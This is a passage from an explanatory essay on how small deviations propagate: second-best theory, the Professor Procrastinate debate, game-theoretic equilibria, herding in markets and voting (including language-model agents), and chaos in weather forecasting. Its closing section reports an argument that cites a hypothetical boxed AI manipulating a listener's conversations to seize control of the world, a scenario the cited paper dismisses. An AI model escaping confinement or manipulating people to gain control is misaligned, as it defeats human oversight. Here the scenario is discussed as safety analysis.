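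All this happens because the first term ties the two settings together. Without it, the best y would be 1 whatever happened to x, just as the ideal advice stays right for unrelated patients. If the first term were instead (x − y)², so that the two settings had to match, the best response to x = 0 would be y = 1/3. When one step fails, the next should be increased if the steps can replace each other, but reduced if they have to match. So someone who knows only that part of a plan has failed can't tell which way to adjust the rest.

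This suggests a case for keeping to the ideal step. If x is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and whoever sets y cannot find out which, then y = 1 is the best choice after all, with an expected loss of 1.5 compared with 2.17 for y = 5/3. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that, under quite general conditions, governments should meet the ideal conditions one at a time when they can reach neither the best outcome nor the second best. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of a policy change depends on its context. He had already complained in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) that general rules for piecemeal improvement often rest on unrealistic models containing only a few of an economy's many distortions.

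In the heater example, y = 1 is right only because errors in x are equally likely in either direction. If x is 0 three-quarters of the time and 2 the rest, the best y is 4/3. People who depart from a plan often err mainly in one direction, for instance by skipping steps, so a planner who knows them will usually have some reason to adjust the ideal step. But the right adjustment can be hard to estimate, and *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory's use in policy analysis as "filling imaginary economic boxes".

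### Professor Procrastinate

The theory may also apply outside economics. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that it bears on which moral and political principles to adopt in the first place. Moral philosophers have long debated a version of the problem in which the person deciding whether to take the first step is also the one who would fail to follow it up.

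A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before an important job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and end up with a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes it, the student will get no job at all. She is able to write the review, but if she agrees, she will put it off until it is too late. Should she agree? Holly Smith devised the case in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) is the best-known discussion of it.

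Actualists judge an act by what the agent would actually do next, so they conclude that Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists judge it by what she could do next, and conclude that she should agree because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. In the terms used for chess, actualists compare her choices by Q^H, and possibilists by something close to Q*.

Possibilism can require the act that leads to the worst result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) strengthens this objection with a variant in which the student who gets no job offer commits suicide. Possibilists still hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, even if it is certain that she won't write the review. They reply by distinguishing her unconditional obligation to agree and write the review from her conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it.

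A friend who knows Procrastinate's habits should surely advise her to decline. Possibilists can agree, because the friend must also do the best she can, and the friend can't make Procrastinate write the review. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, that person should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right.

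Given this reply, the chess study can't settle the dispute. A possibilist can accept all its results as findings about how an assistant should help someone whose later moves it doesn't control. The study also differs from Procrastinate's case because a weak player lacks the skill to find the difficult moves, whereas Procrastinate could write her review and chooses not to.

The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. On this view, Procrastinate has no duty to agree because she is unreliable, while a conscientious colleague in the same position would have to do the work. The encyclopedia also describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies he ought to kill one today. Actualists answer that nine more people will die if we ignore what he would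 really do.

Jackson and Pargetter also reply that each obligation is relative to a set of options. If the options are agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If they are the complete courses of action open to her, she ought to agree and write the review. She can't do both, which looks like a contradiction, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that she could still do everything she ought. If she agreed and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that she would put it off, so she would have had no duty to decline. This view requires them to deny the plausible rule that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Critics also complain that it leaves open which of the two obligations she should act on.

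Possibilism can also excuse a bad character. Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues for giving to charity. If he reads Singer, he will donate his spare money tomorrow. Otherwise, he will spend it on more games. He finds philosophy tedious, so playing games and then donating would be just as good overall as reading Singer and then donating. Possibilism therefore permits him to play games tonight, even though he won't donate if he does. Actualism requires him to read Singer because it considers how tonight's choice affects what he will do tomorrow.

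A third group, the securitists, count a later act as one of a person's options only if she can make sure now that she will do it. On their view, Procrastinate should agree to write the review if something she can do or decide today would get it written, such as making a firm decision or promising the student to go through the paper together on a fixed day, and she should then take that step. Otherwise, she should decline.

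## Do other people's reactions magnify a deviation or undo it?

When Professor Procrastinate declines, the student asks somebody else for comments, which limits the harm. In other cases people may cover for a mistake, copy it or punish it, and the harm from a changed step depends on which they do. Calculating an action value Q(s, a) therefore requires a policy for everybody involved, including what they would do in situations nobody intended to create.

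### Moves that nobody meant to make

Game theorists call a player's policy a strategy. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing hers while the others keep theirs. By this definition, an equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out.

Suppose a woman is thinking of opening a café opposite an existing one. If she stays away, she earns 0 and the owner of the existing café earns 5. If she opens and he puts up with it, they earn 2 each. If she opens and he starts a price war, she loses 1 and he earns 0. He announces that he would start a war, and she stays away. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, since she would lose 1 by opening and he earns 5 whatever he plans to do if she opens. But if she signed the lease by mistake, he would not start a war, because he would rather earn 2 than 0.

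The economist Reinhard Selten had dealt with such threats in 1965 by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points nobody expects to reach, which economists now call a subgame perfect equilibrium. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975), Selten explains that this definition had not removed every difficulty with the unreached parts of a game, and he introduces a further test. It assumes that players' hands may tremble, so every possible move has some small chance of happening by accident. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria of the game with trembles as the probability of trembling shrinks to zero. If the woman signs a lease by accident one time in a hundred, the owner's threat lowers his average payoff by 0.02, and he does better to drop it.

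The trembling-hand test also applies when there is no later stage to examine. Suppose two colleagues each get a bonus of 1 if both sign a form, and nothing otherwise. If neither signs, neither can gain by signing alone, so this is an equilibrium. It fails the test because signing is better if there is any chance that the other will sign by accident.

A subgame perfect equilibrium specifies what every player does after every possible sequence of moves, so there are too many alternatives to check one by one. The one-shot deviation principle makes the check manageable. Game Theory 101's *The One-Shot Deviation Principle* states that a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain by deviating at a single stage and keeping to her strategy everywhere else. Lecture notes from NYU trace the principle to Blackwell's 1965 work on problems with one decision-maker. It carries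 over to games because each player faces such a problem when the others' strategies are held fixed. When the number of steps is fixed, the principle follows from Kakade and Langford's identity for adding up departures.

Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, gives two conditions. Players must be able to observe one another's earlier moves, and events in the distant future must matter less and less. The second condition holds in any game that ends after a fixed number of steps, and in the usual endless games where later rewards count for less. The NYU notes give an example where it fails. Someone chooses a or b at every step forever, and earns 1 if she chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If she always chooses b, she earns 0, and changing one step, or even a thousand, would not help her, although choosing a every time would earn her 1.

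### One slip between two neighbours

Ann and Ben take water from the same stream. Each week, each can take the agreed share, which game theorists call cooperating (C), or take more, which they call defecting (D). Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that person earns 5 and the other 0. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single week, defecting earns more whatever the other person does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

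Ann and Ben have cooperated for years when Ann misreads a gauge and takes too much. Each pair of letters in the table gives Ann's move and then Ben's. The last column shows what each earns over the 100 weeks after the slip if both follow the rule on the left.

| Rule | Slip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Next 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slip occurs | C C | C C | C C | C C | C C | 300 |
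| Win-stay, lose-shift | D C | D D | C C | C C | C C | 298 |
| Tit for tat | D C | C D | D C | C D | D C | 250 |
| Permanent retaliation | D C | D D | D D | D D | D D | 100 |

Under permanent retaliation, once either player defects, both defect forever. Under tit for tat, each copies the other's last move, so in week 1 Ben copies Ann's defection and Ann copies his cooperation. They swap moves in week 2 and keep alternating, with one earning 5 and the other 0 each week. Under win-stay, lose-shift, each repeats a move that just earned 5 or 3 and changes one that just earned 1 or 0. Ann's defection earned her 5 and Ben's cooperation earned him 0, so both defect in week 1. Each then earns 1, so both return to cooperating in week 2.

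After the same misread gauge, each of them loses 2, 50 or 200 over those 100 weeks, depending only on how they respond. (In the week of the slip, Ann gains 2 and Ben loses 3.) Tit for tat does even worse if slips keep happening. Another slip can end the alternation by restoring cooperation, but it is just as likely to start a run of mutual defection. In the long run, two neighbours who follow tit for tat average about 2.25 a week instead of 3, even if slips are very rare.

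Win-stay, lose-shift may encourage people to "slip" on purpose, even though it looks like the best of the three rules. We can check for this with the one-shot deviation principle. If each week counts 0.9 times as much as the week before, then under permanent retaliation Ann gains 2 at once by defecting deliberately but loses 2 in every later week, which adds up to 18, so she won't try it. Under win-stay, lose-shift, she gains 2 now and loses 2 only in the following week, which counts as 1.8, so she comes out ahead by cheating. Tit for tat deters Ann, but it fails the check after she slips. Ben is then supposed to defect, which is worth about 26 to him, but letting the slip pass is worth 30.

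So permanent retaliation is the only one of the three that is subgame perfect with these numbers, but it also does the most harm after an honest mistake. After such a mistake, both neighbours would gain by agreeing to forget it and start again. If Ann expects them to do this, the threat of retaliation may not deter her.

One rule deters cheating without ruining the neighbours over an accident. Whoever slips cooperates the next week while the other defects, and then both go back to cooperating. Anyone who refuses must still make amends this way later. If Ann slips, she earns 5 and then 0 over two weeks, while Ben earns 0 and then 5. Each would otherwise have earned 3 and 3, so each ends up only 1 behind. The rule passes the one-shot check at 0.9, because nobody gains by cheating or by refusing to make amends. But it works only if both can see who took the extra water. If Ben knows only that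 his field is dry, he may punish Ann for a drought.

### An extra ball in the urn

People in a crowd seldom know who did what, but they see totals, such as sales, votes or the length of a queue. An early choice can affect many later ones by changing the total. The standard model of this kind of path dependence is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

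If r of the n balls are red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n, so the expected share of red afterwards is

(r + r/n) / (n + 1) = r/n

which is what it was before. The expected final share therefore equals the share at the start. Starting with one ball of each colour, it is 1/2. Adding one extra red ball before the first draw raises it to 2/3. If someone adds the extra ball later, when there are 50 of each colour, it rises only to 51/101, or 0.505. A small disturbance to a chaotic system such as the weather can grow large whenever it happens, but in the urn it has to come early.

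Even the early ball changes only the odds. Adding it to the starting pair gives red a 75 per cent chance of ending with the majority, while adding it when the urn holds 50 of each colour gives red a 54 per cent chance. Someone who watched a single urn fill up with red could not tell whether the extra ball was responsible.

Unlike urns, people have preferences of their own. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) works out when copying is strong enough to keep a bad early choice in the lead. He defines the better of two options as the one that at least half of people would choose if they didn't know what others had chosen. The worse option can keep its lead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. In the Pólya urn, this probability always equals the share, so the urn only just meets the condition.

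In van de Rijt's example, only 15 per cent of people would choose the worse option on their own, but by chance 95 per cent of the first people to choose have picked it. If the next people compromise between their own taste and the crowd's, about 55 per cent of them will pick it. That is still a majority, but it lowers the option's overall share, so the people after them feel less pressure to choose it and its share keeps falling.

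This can take a while. Suppose the 95 per cent is 19 of the first 20 choices, and each later person's chance of choosing the worse option is halfway between 15 per cent and its share of the choices so far. The worse option then stays in the lead for roughly the first hundred choices, and after 320 it still has about 35 per cent of the total. Someone who stopped watching after 60 choices would conclude that the early accident had decided the outcome.

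Van de Rijt reanalysed six experiments in which researchers had made a worse option look popular, and found that the better option was recovering in all of them. One was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people said which of three lines matched another. When everyone before them gave the same wrong answer, 37 per cent of participants repeated it, but when one of the others gave the right answer, only 9 per cent did. None of the six experiments ran long enough to show the whole recovery, so van de Rijt ran a new one with longer sequences of choices. The better option ended up firmly ahead in every trial.

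### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

In most markets we see only one outcome, so we can't tell how differently things might have turned out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

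The researchers did this twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top. The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. They compared this with the difference between random halves of the group that saw no counts. They needed that comparison because a song averaged only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment, so its share would have varied somewhat by luck alone.

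In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another more than the random halves did, and popular songs had a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success in the group without counts. They report that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that "any other result was possible". They conclude that experts fail to predict hits because there are limits to what anyone could predict, however much they knew about the songs or the listeners.

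However, van de Rijt's reanalysis found that mismatches between a song's quality and its popularity shrank as the experiments went on, and were apparently still shrinking when they ended. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated his calculation by splitting the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and correlating each half with the songs' popularity in the group that saw no download counts. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second, and it rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Early accidents therefore faded, but more slowly in the second experiment, where the display favoured popular songs and later downloads were still some way from matching a ranking by quality.

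Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues also argue, from their own experiment, that social influence does not have to make a market unpredictable (*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*).

A more recent experiment let people change the goods as well as choose among them. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, had 1,008 people pick a small black-and-white image from a collection, alter up to 24 of its 256 pixels and add the result to the collection. They ran 128 collections for 60 rounds each, and in half of them participants could see how often others had chosen each image. Success was more unequal in those collections, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61 (0 is complete equality and 1 is complete inequality). The images were also less varied, and later ones stayed closer to earlier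 ones, so the starting image had a longer-lasting influence. For most of the experiment, raters found the images in those collections less creative. That difference shrank or reversed in the last 12 rounds, possibly because people who made smaller changes also did less to spoil good images, but the evidence for a reversal is weak.

### A single vote

The worlds in the music experiments differed only by chance. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment that deliberately changed one early step and tracked what followed. Over five months, the researchers manipulated the ratings of comments on a news site, 101,281 of them according to MIT News. Some comments started with one extra positive vote, some started with one negative vote, and the rest were a control group.

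The extra positive vote made the first person to see a comment 32 per cent more likely to vote for it, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People did not vote these comments down more often than others, so downvotes did not offset the advantage, and final scores averaged 25 per cent higher. The researchers detected this herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, general news or "fun".

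Negative votes had no comparable effect on final scores. Taylor (2013) explains in a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some people added downvotes while others voted the comment up to correct an unfair rating, and over time the two reactions cancelled out.

The difference between positive and negative votes does not hold everywhere. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, found that negative votes had a lasting negative effect on Reddit. They studied 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, casting random votes on about two thirds of each and leaving the rest alone as a control group.

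| Average change in final score | After one positive vote | After one negative vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | No clear change |
| Posts on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | No clear change | −37% |

The way the sites display comments probably explains much of this. The news site did not sort comments by popularity, so readers could still see a comment with a negative vote and vote it back up. Reddit moves items with low scores down and by default shows only the top 200 comments under a post. Glenski and Weninger suggest that a single negative vote may be enough to push a comment out of sight in a long discussion. Readers who never see the comment can't correct its rating. Van de Rijt likewise limits his results to cases where unpopular options stay as easy to find as popular ones.

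The effect was also uneven across posts, which the averages don't show. Half of the Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, whatever vote they had received. The extra vote mattered mostly for the few that became very popular, and posts that received a positive one were 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. The best guess for any particular post is that one vote would change its score very little, with a small chance of a large change.

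*Good Question!* (2026) describes an experiment that added random positive votes on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. It stresses that a vote there both encourages the author and changes what other users see, whereas Wikipedia badges do not affect how the site ranks content. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards. The awards did not make recipients more active or raise the impact of what they wrote afterwards. Awards openly given at random by a bot could reduce both.

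A deviation can draw a large response that doesn't undo it. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) varied the comments that about a million people saw beneath a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts. Supportive comments had little effect compared with no comments, while hostile ones raised reactions, comments and clicks by 15 to 43 per cent. In a separate survey experiment, similar hostile comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation, so the extra activity on Facebook may not have come from readers rallying round it, the way some readers did on the news site.

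### Crowds of language models

Software agents increasingly react to one another's choices too. Hashemi and colleagues recreated the music experiment with 168,480 agents, each a language model with an invented age, background and taste in music. The agents read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, agents in one world saw no recommendation counts. Agents in the other 16 worlds saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and eight of those worlds listed the songs in order of popularity.

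Visible counts pulled every model away from its independent judgement. By a standard measure, the models' recommendations shifted on average about nine times as far as people's when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were ordered by popularity. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models with random order and for all 13 with the ordered list. In the human data, this was true only with the ordered list. The shift back towards quality occurred in 15 of the 16 human worlds but was much less consistent among the models, whose average change with ordered lists was close to zero.

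More capable models were less easily swayed, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure with the ordered list. The comparison with people is rough, because the humans listened to music and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Each group of agents consisted of copies of a single model, so a mixed group might behave differently.

Language models are not always swayed by earlier votes. In a test reported in *Bias Cascade* (2026), 12 simulated readers voted in turn on a comment about longer library hours. The comment started at 0, +1 or −1, and all 12 readers voted for it each time, giving final scores of 12, 13 and 11. Their reactions neither magnified nor undid the one-point difference made by the first vote. The model had correctly predicted that a positive first vote would attract more votes from real people, but its simulated readers did not behave that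 way.

### The keyboard dispute

In all these experiments, popularity did not make a song more useful. Van de Rijt excludes products that become more valuable as more people use them, for which an early lead may be much harder to reverse. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that this layout won through early accidents. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, switching was too costly for any one typist or firm, although US Navy tests had suggested that retraining would pay for itself within days.

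Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 had found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. They also pointed out that QWERTY typewriters had beaten many rivals in an open market, including in public typing contests.

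Both sides agree that a layout from the 1870s is still in use, but they disagree about whether the market failed to adopt a better one. If Dvorak's layout is only slightly faster, keeping QWERTY makes sense given the cost of retraining, and the early accidents did little harm. The typewriter market developed only once, so nobody can observe which layout would have won after a different start.

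## How far ahead can the effects of a small physical change be predicted?

Around 1960, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz accidentally reran a computer simulation of the weather from a slightly different starting point. He was using a simple model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wanted to look at part of the results again, so he started the run midway by typing in numbers from an earlier printout. According to the American Physical Society, he came back an hour later to find the new weather diverging from the old so fast that within a few simulated months the two had nothing in common.

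"I thought it was machine trouble at first," Edward Lorenz told Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. His computer often broke down, but this time it was working properly. The magazine dates the accident to 1959, though other accounts say 1961. The computer stored numbers to six decimal places, such as .506127, but the printout gave only three, according to his Los Angeles Times obituary (2008). If he typed .506, he changed that number by about one part in 4,000.

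### Weather that never repeats

The model in the accident had 12 equations. Lorenz then looked for something simpler, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine recounts, and ended up with three. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lorenz equations* gives them as:

dx/dt = −σx + σy

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = −bz + xy

The Lorenz equations describe a layer of fluid between a warm lower plate and a cooler upper one. The variable x measures how fast the fluid turns over, y the temperature difference between its rising and sinking parts, and z how far the temperature departs from an even gradient between the plates. The constants σ, r and b represent the fluid's properties, the strength of the heating and the shape of the circulation. The model is "a gross simplification" of convection in the atmosphere, according to a description from Caltech, partly because the fluid moves in only two dimensions. With the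 usual settings of σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, the fluid turns one way for a while and then the other, and its motion never exactly repeats, although nothing in the equations is random.

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) proved that this failure to repeat comes with sensitivity to small changes. Suppose today's weather is almost the same as the weather on some past day. If small differences stayed small, the weather from now on would stay close to what followed that day, and history would nearly repeat itself. If history doesn't nearly repeat itself, small differences must grow.

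The proof covers systems that keep returning close to their earlier states. Lorenz thought it implausible that the atmosphere does not do this, because long-range forecasting would then get harder the longer we waited to master it.

### What a better measurement buys

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which small differences grow. If two runs start a small distance d₀ apart, then after a time t the distance between them is roughly

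d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

More exactly, λ is the value that (1/t) · ln[d(t)/d₀] approaches over a long time when d₀ is vanishingly small. A positive λ means that nearby starting states separate exponentially. The time until an error grows to some size D, large enough to make the forecast useless, is then

t = ln(D/d₀) / λ

For Lorenz's three equations at their usual settings, λ is about 0.906. At that rate, an initial error of 0.0001 grows to 10 after 12.7 time units. Measuring a thousand times more accurately reduces the initial error to 0.0000001, but extends the forecast by only 7.6 units. The forecast can be extended as far as one likes, but every further 7.6 units requires another thousandfold improvement in accuracy.

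The difference between two runs can't grow forever, because the system never leaves a limited region called its attractor. At these settings, x stays between about −20 and 20. Once the difference is comparable to the size of the attractor, the runs are no more alike than two states picked at random from it. But they have the same long-run averages, because both stay on the same attractor. Lorenz noted that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even when its details are not.

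Lorenz returned to this point in a later book, *The Essence of Chaos* (2005), with the example of a leaf falling from a maple tree. Something a person did a day or so earlier has presumably changed the wind, and therefore the leaf's path, but only to another path "that might equally well have been anticipated".

A change to the conditions that drive the system can have a lasting effect that is easy to predict. If someone turns the heating down until r is 0.5, the fluid comes to rest from any starting state. Stirring the fluid once makes its later motion unpredictable but doesn't change its averages. (Outside a simulation, nobody could say what the fluid would have been doing on a given day without the stir.) A stir leaves the averages unchanged only if the system has a single attractor. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, each history settles on its own final share of red balls.

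### A horizon that may not move

In 1969, Lorenz published a stronger claim about real weather, which he explained in a 1972 talk about whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Palmer (2024) argues in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that this claim, not the three equations of 1963, is the real butterfly effect.

A weather system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. Errors in the position and strength of the system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Errors in the eddies soon cause errors in the clouds, and then in the weather system. Observing smaller eddies helps, but errors grow fastest in those still too small to see.

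Palmer illustrates this with the boxes into which a weather model divides the atmosphere. The best global models use boxes about 10 km wide and treat the air inside each one as uniform. Suppose that forecasts are good for 7 days. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, halving the width of the boxes adds 3.5 days. Halving it again adds 1.75, and the total can never exceed

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

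The table compares this with ordinary chaos, in which every error doubles in 3.5 days. Each improvement halves the initial error in ordinary chaos and the width of the boxes in Palmer's example.

| Number of halvings | Forecast range, ordinary chaos | Forecast range, many scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 12.25 days |
| 3 | 17.5 days | 13.1 days |
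| 10 | 42 days | 13.99 days |

Lorenz wrote in his 1969 abstract that the time available for prediction "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". The equations of fluid motion are deterministic, so someone with no initial error could still forecast indefinitely. Palmer reconciles these claims by arguing that a very small error and no error can have quite different results. By analogy, someone who bites into an apple and finds a tiny piece of maggot has eaten nearly all of it, but someone who finds no maggot may not have eaten any. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way, and the question is related to an unsolved Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

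The number of days is also open to dispute. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 study in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Later, more detailed simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. Lorenz later accepted the criticism that his 1969 model left out some of the processes that create and weaken storms.

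Any such figure is an average, so forecasters find out how predictable the weather is on a given day by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and seeing how far they spread. Palmer reports that aid agencies now send supplies before a storm arrives if enough of these forecasts agree, whereas they used to wait for the disaster. The agencies can act on a 60 per cent chance of a flood without knowing which of the 50 forecasts is right.

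### Accurate models without butterflies

Most AI weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather. They use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours or a day later, then repeat the process to reach further ahead. Many now match or beat the best physics-based models by common measures of accuracy. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, reproduced the butterfly effect. They took a realistic error in the starting state and divided it by 1,000. This tiny error at first grew very quickly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather.

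*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in four newer models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but did not show the expected rapid early growth at small scales. The evidence for the second finding is limited because the study used only one starting date and, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with differences that were already as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM started with differences small enough to test whether they would grow, and they did not.

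Palmer suggests that the effect is absent from the models' training data because the errors in the data's small-scale features are already as large as they can be. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the data are too coarse to include the small, fast motions through which tiny errors grow.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how training data affects a neural network's forecasts, using a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design, varying only the variables and time intervals in the training data. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect, in which small errors grow explosively. A network trained on all the variables at the shortest interval did reproduce it, but its forecasts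 were about seven times worse. The researchers then compared the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the one-hour version, which showed error growth resembling the butterfly effect.

The one-hour version also has to run 24 times to cover a day, so some of its lost accuracy may come from errors it adds at each step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect, and they note that the one-hour version produces more small-scale variation than the records contain. The artificial system is better evidence for their explanation because they could control exactly what data each network received.

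They also trained networks to predict the past. Friction and mixing erase differences, so running the physical equations backwards magnifies the slightest error, and the calculation soon fails. Yet a network trained on real weather records could work backwards with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forwards. Such networks therefore differ from the physical equations in how they treat small disturbances. A planner could rely on one to forecast next week's weather and still get a wrong answer about how a small change today would affect it.

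### Thirty days, in hindsight

If the butterfly effect sets a firm limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts, no starting state should produce an accurate forecast for a month. Vonich and Hakim searched for one that would, using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They compared each forecast with the weather that had actually followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again.

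They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. Compared with ordinary GraphCast forecasts, the error after ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent for every starting time. In a smaller set of 61 longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, and some skill was detectable after 33 days. Vonich and Hakim concluded that large-scale atmospheric patterns may be predictable for much longer than two weeks, and that the fast growth of small errors may have little effect on them.

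Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather that actually followed. It also requires starting conditions far more precise than any instrument can measure. In GraphCast, a small difference doubles about once a day, so it grows by a factor of about a billion over 30 days. Consistent with this, Vonich and Hakim found that numbers with about seven significant digits were too coarse for their longest runs, and they had to switch to more precise ones.

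The adjustments may have corrected errors in the estimate of the starting weather, or they may have made up for faults in GraphCast. If the adjusted starting states were closer to the truth, they should help other models as well. They reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21 per cent, after four days, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast at that time.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state alone and adjusted the model. They changed about 90,000 numbers that steer GraphCast's calculations, equal to a quarter of one per cent of its size. This reduced the ten-day error by 86 per cent, about as much as changing the starting state had. Since either change can make the forecast fit past weather much better, a better fit doesn't show whether the starting state or the model caused the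 error.

They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this rule, the changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79 per cent, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent instead of 14 per cent. They say they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting (matching one particular stretch of weather by adjusting enough numbers) begins, which makes them less certain of their interpretation of the 30-day result. For now, the 30-day result is weak evidence against the two-week limit, which is itself unproven.

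### What more intelligence would buy

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that no intelligence could predict the rest of a chain of events once it passes through something chaotic. Some stories about very advanced AI depend on such predictions. In one, a system shut in a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and the resulting chain of events puts the system in control of the world. The paper calls this ridiculous because the chain would pass through something chaotic at some point.

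AI Impacts, a research group, compares pinball with noughts and crosses, which most people can play perfectly, and chess, in which computers have been better than the best people since 1997. In pinball, no player, however clever, can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times before it comes back. If each bounce makes an error ten times larger, a player who knows the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre is out by ten centimetres after five bounces. If she measured the position a thousand times more accurately, her error would reach ten centimetres after eight bounces.

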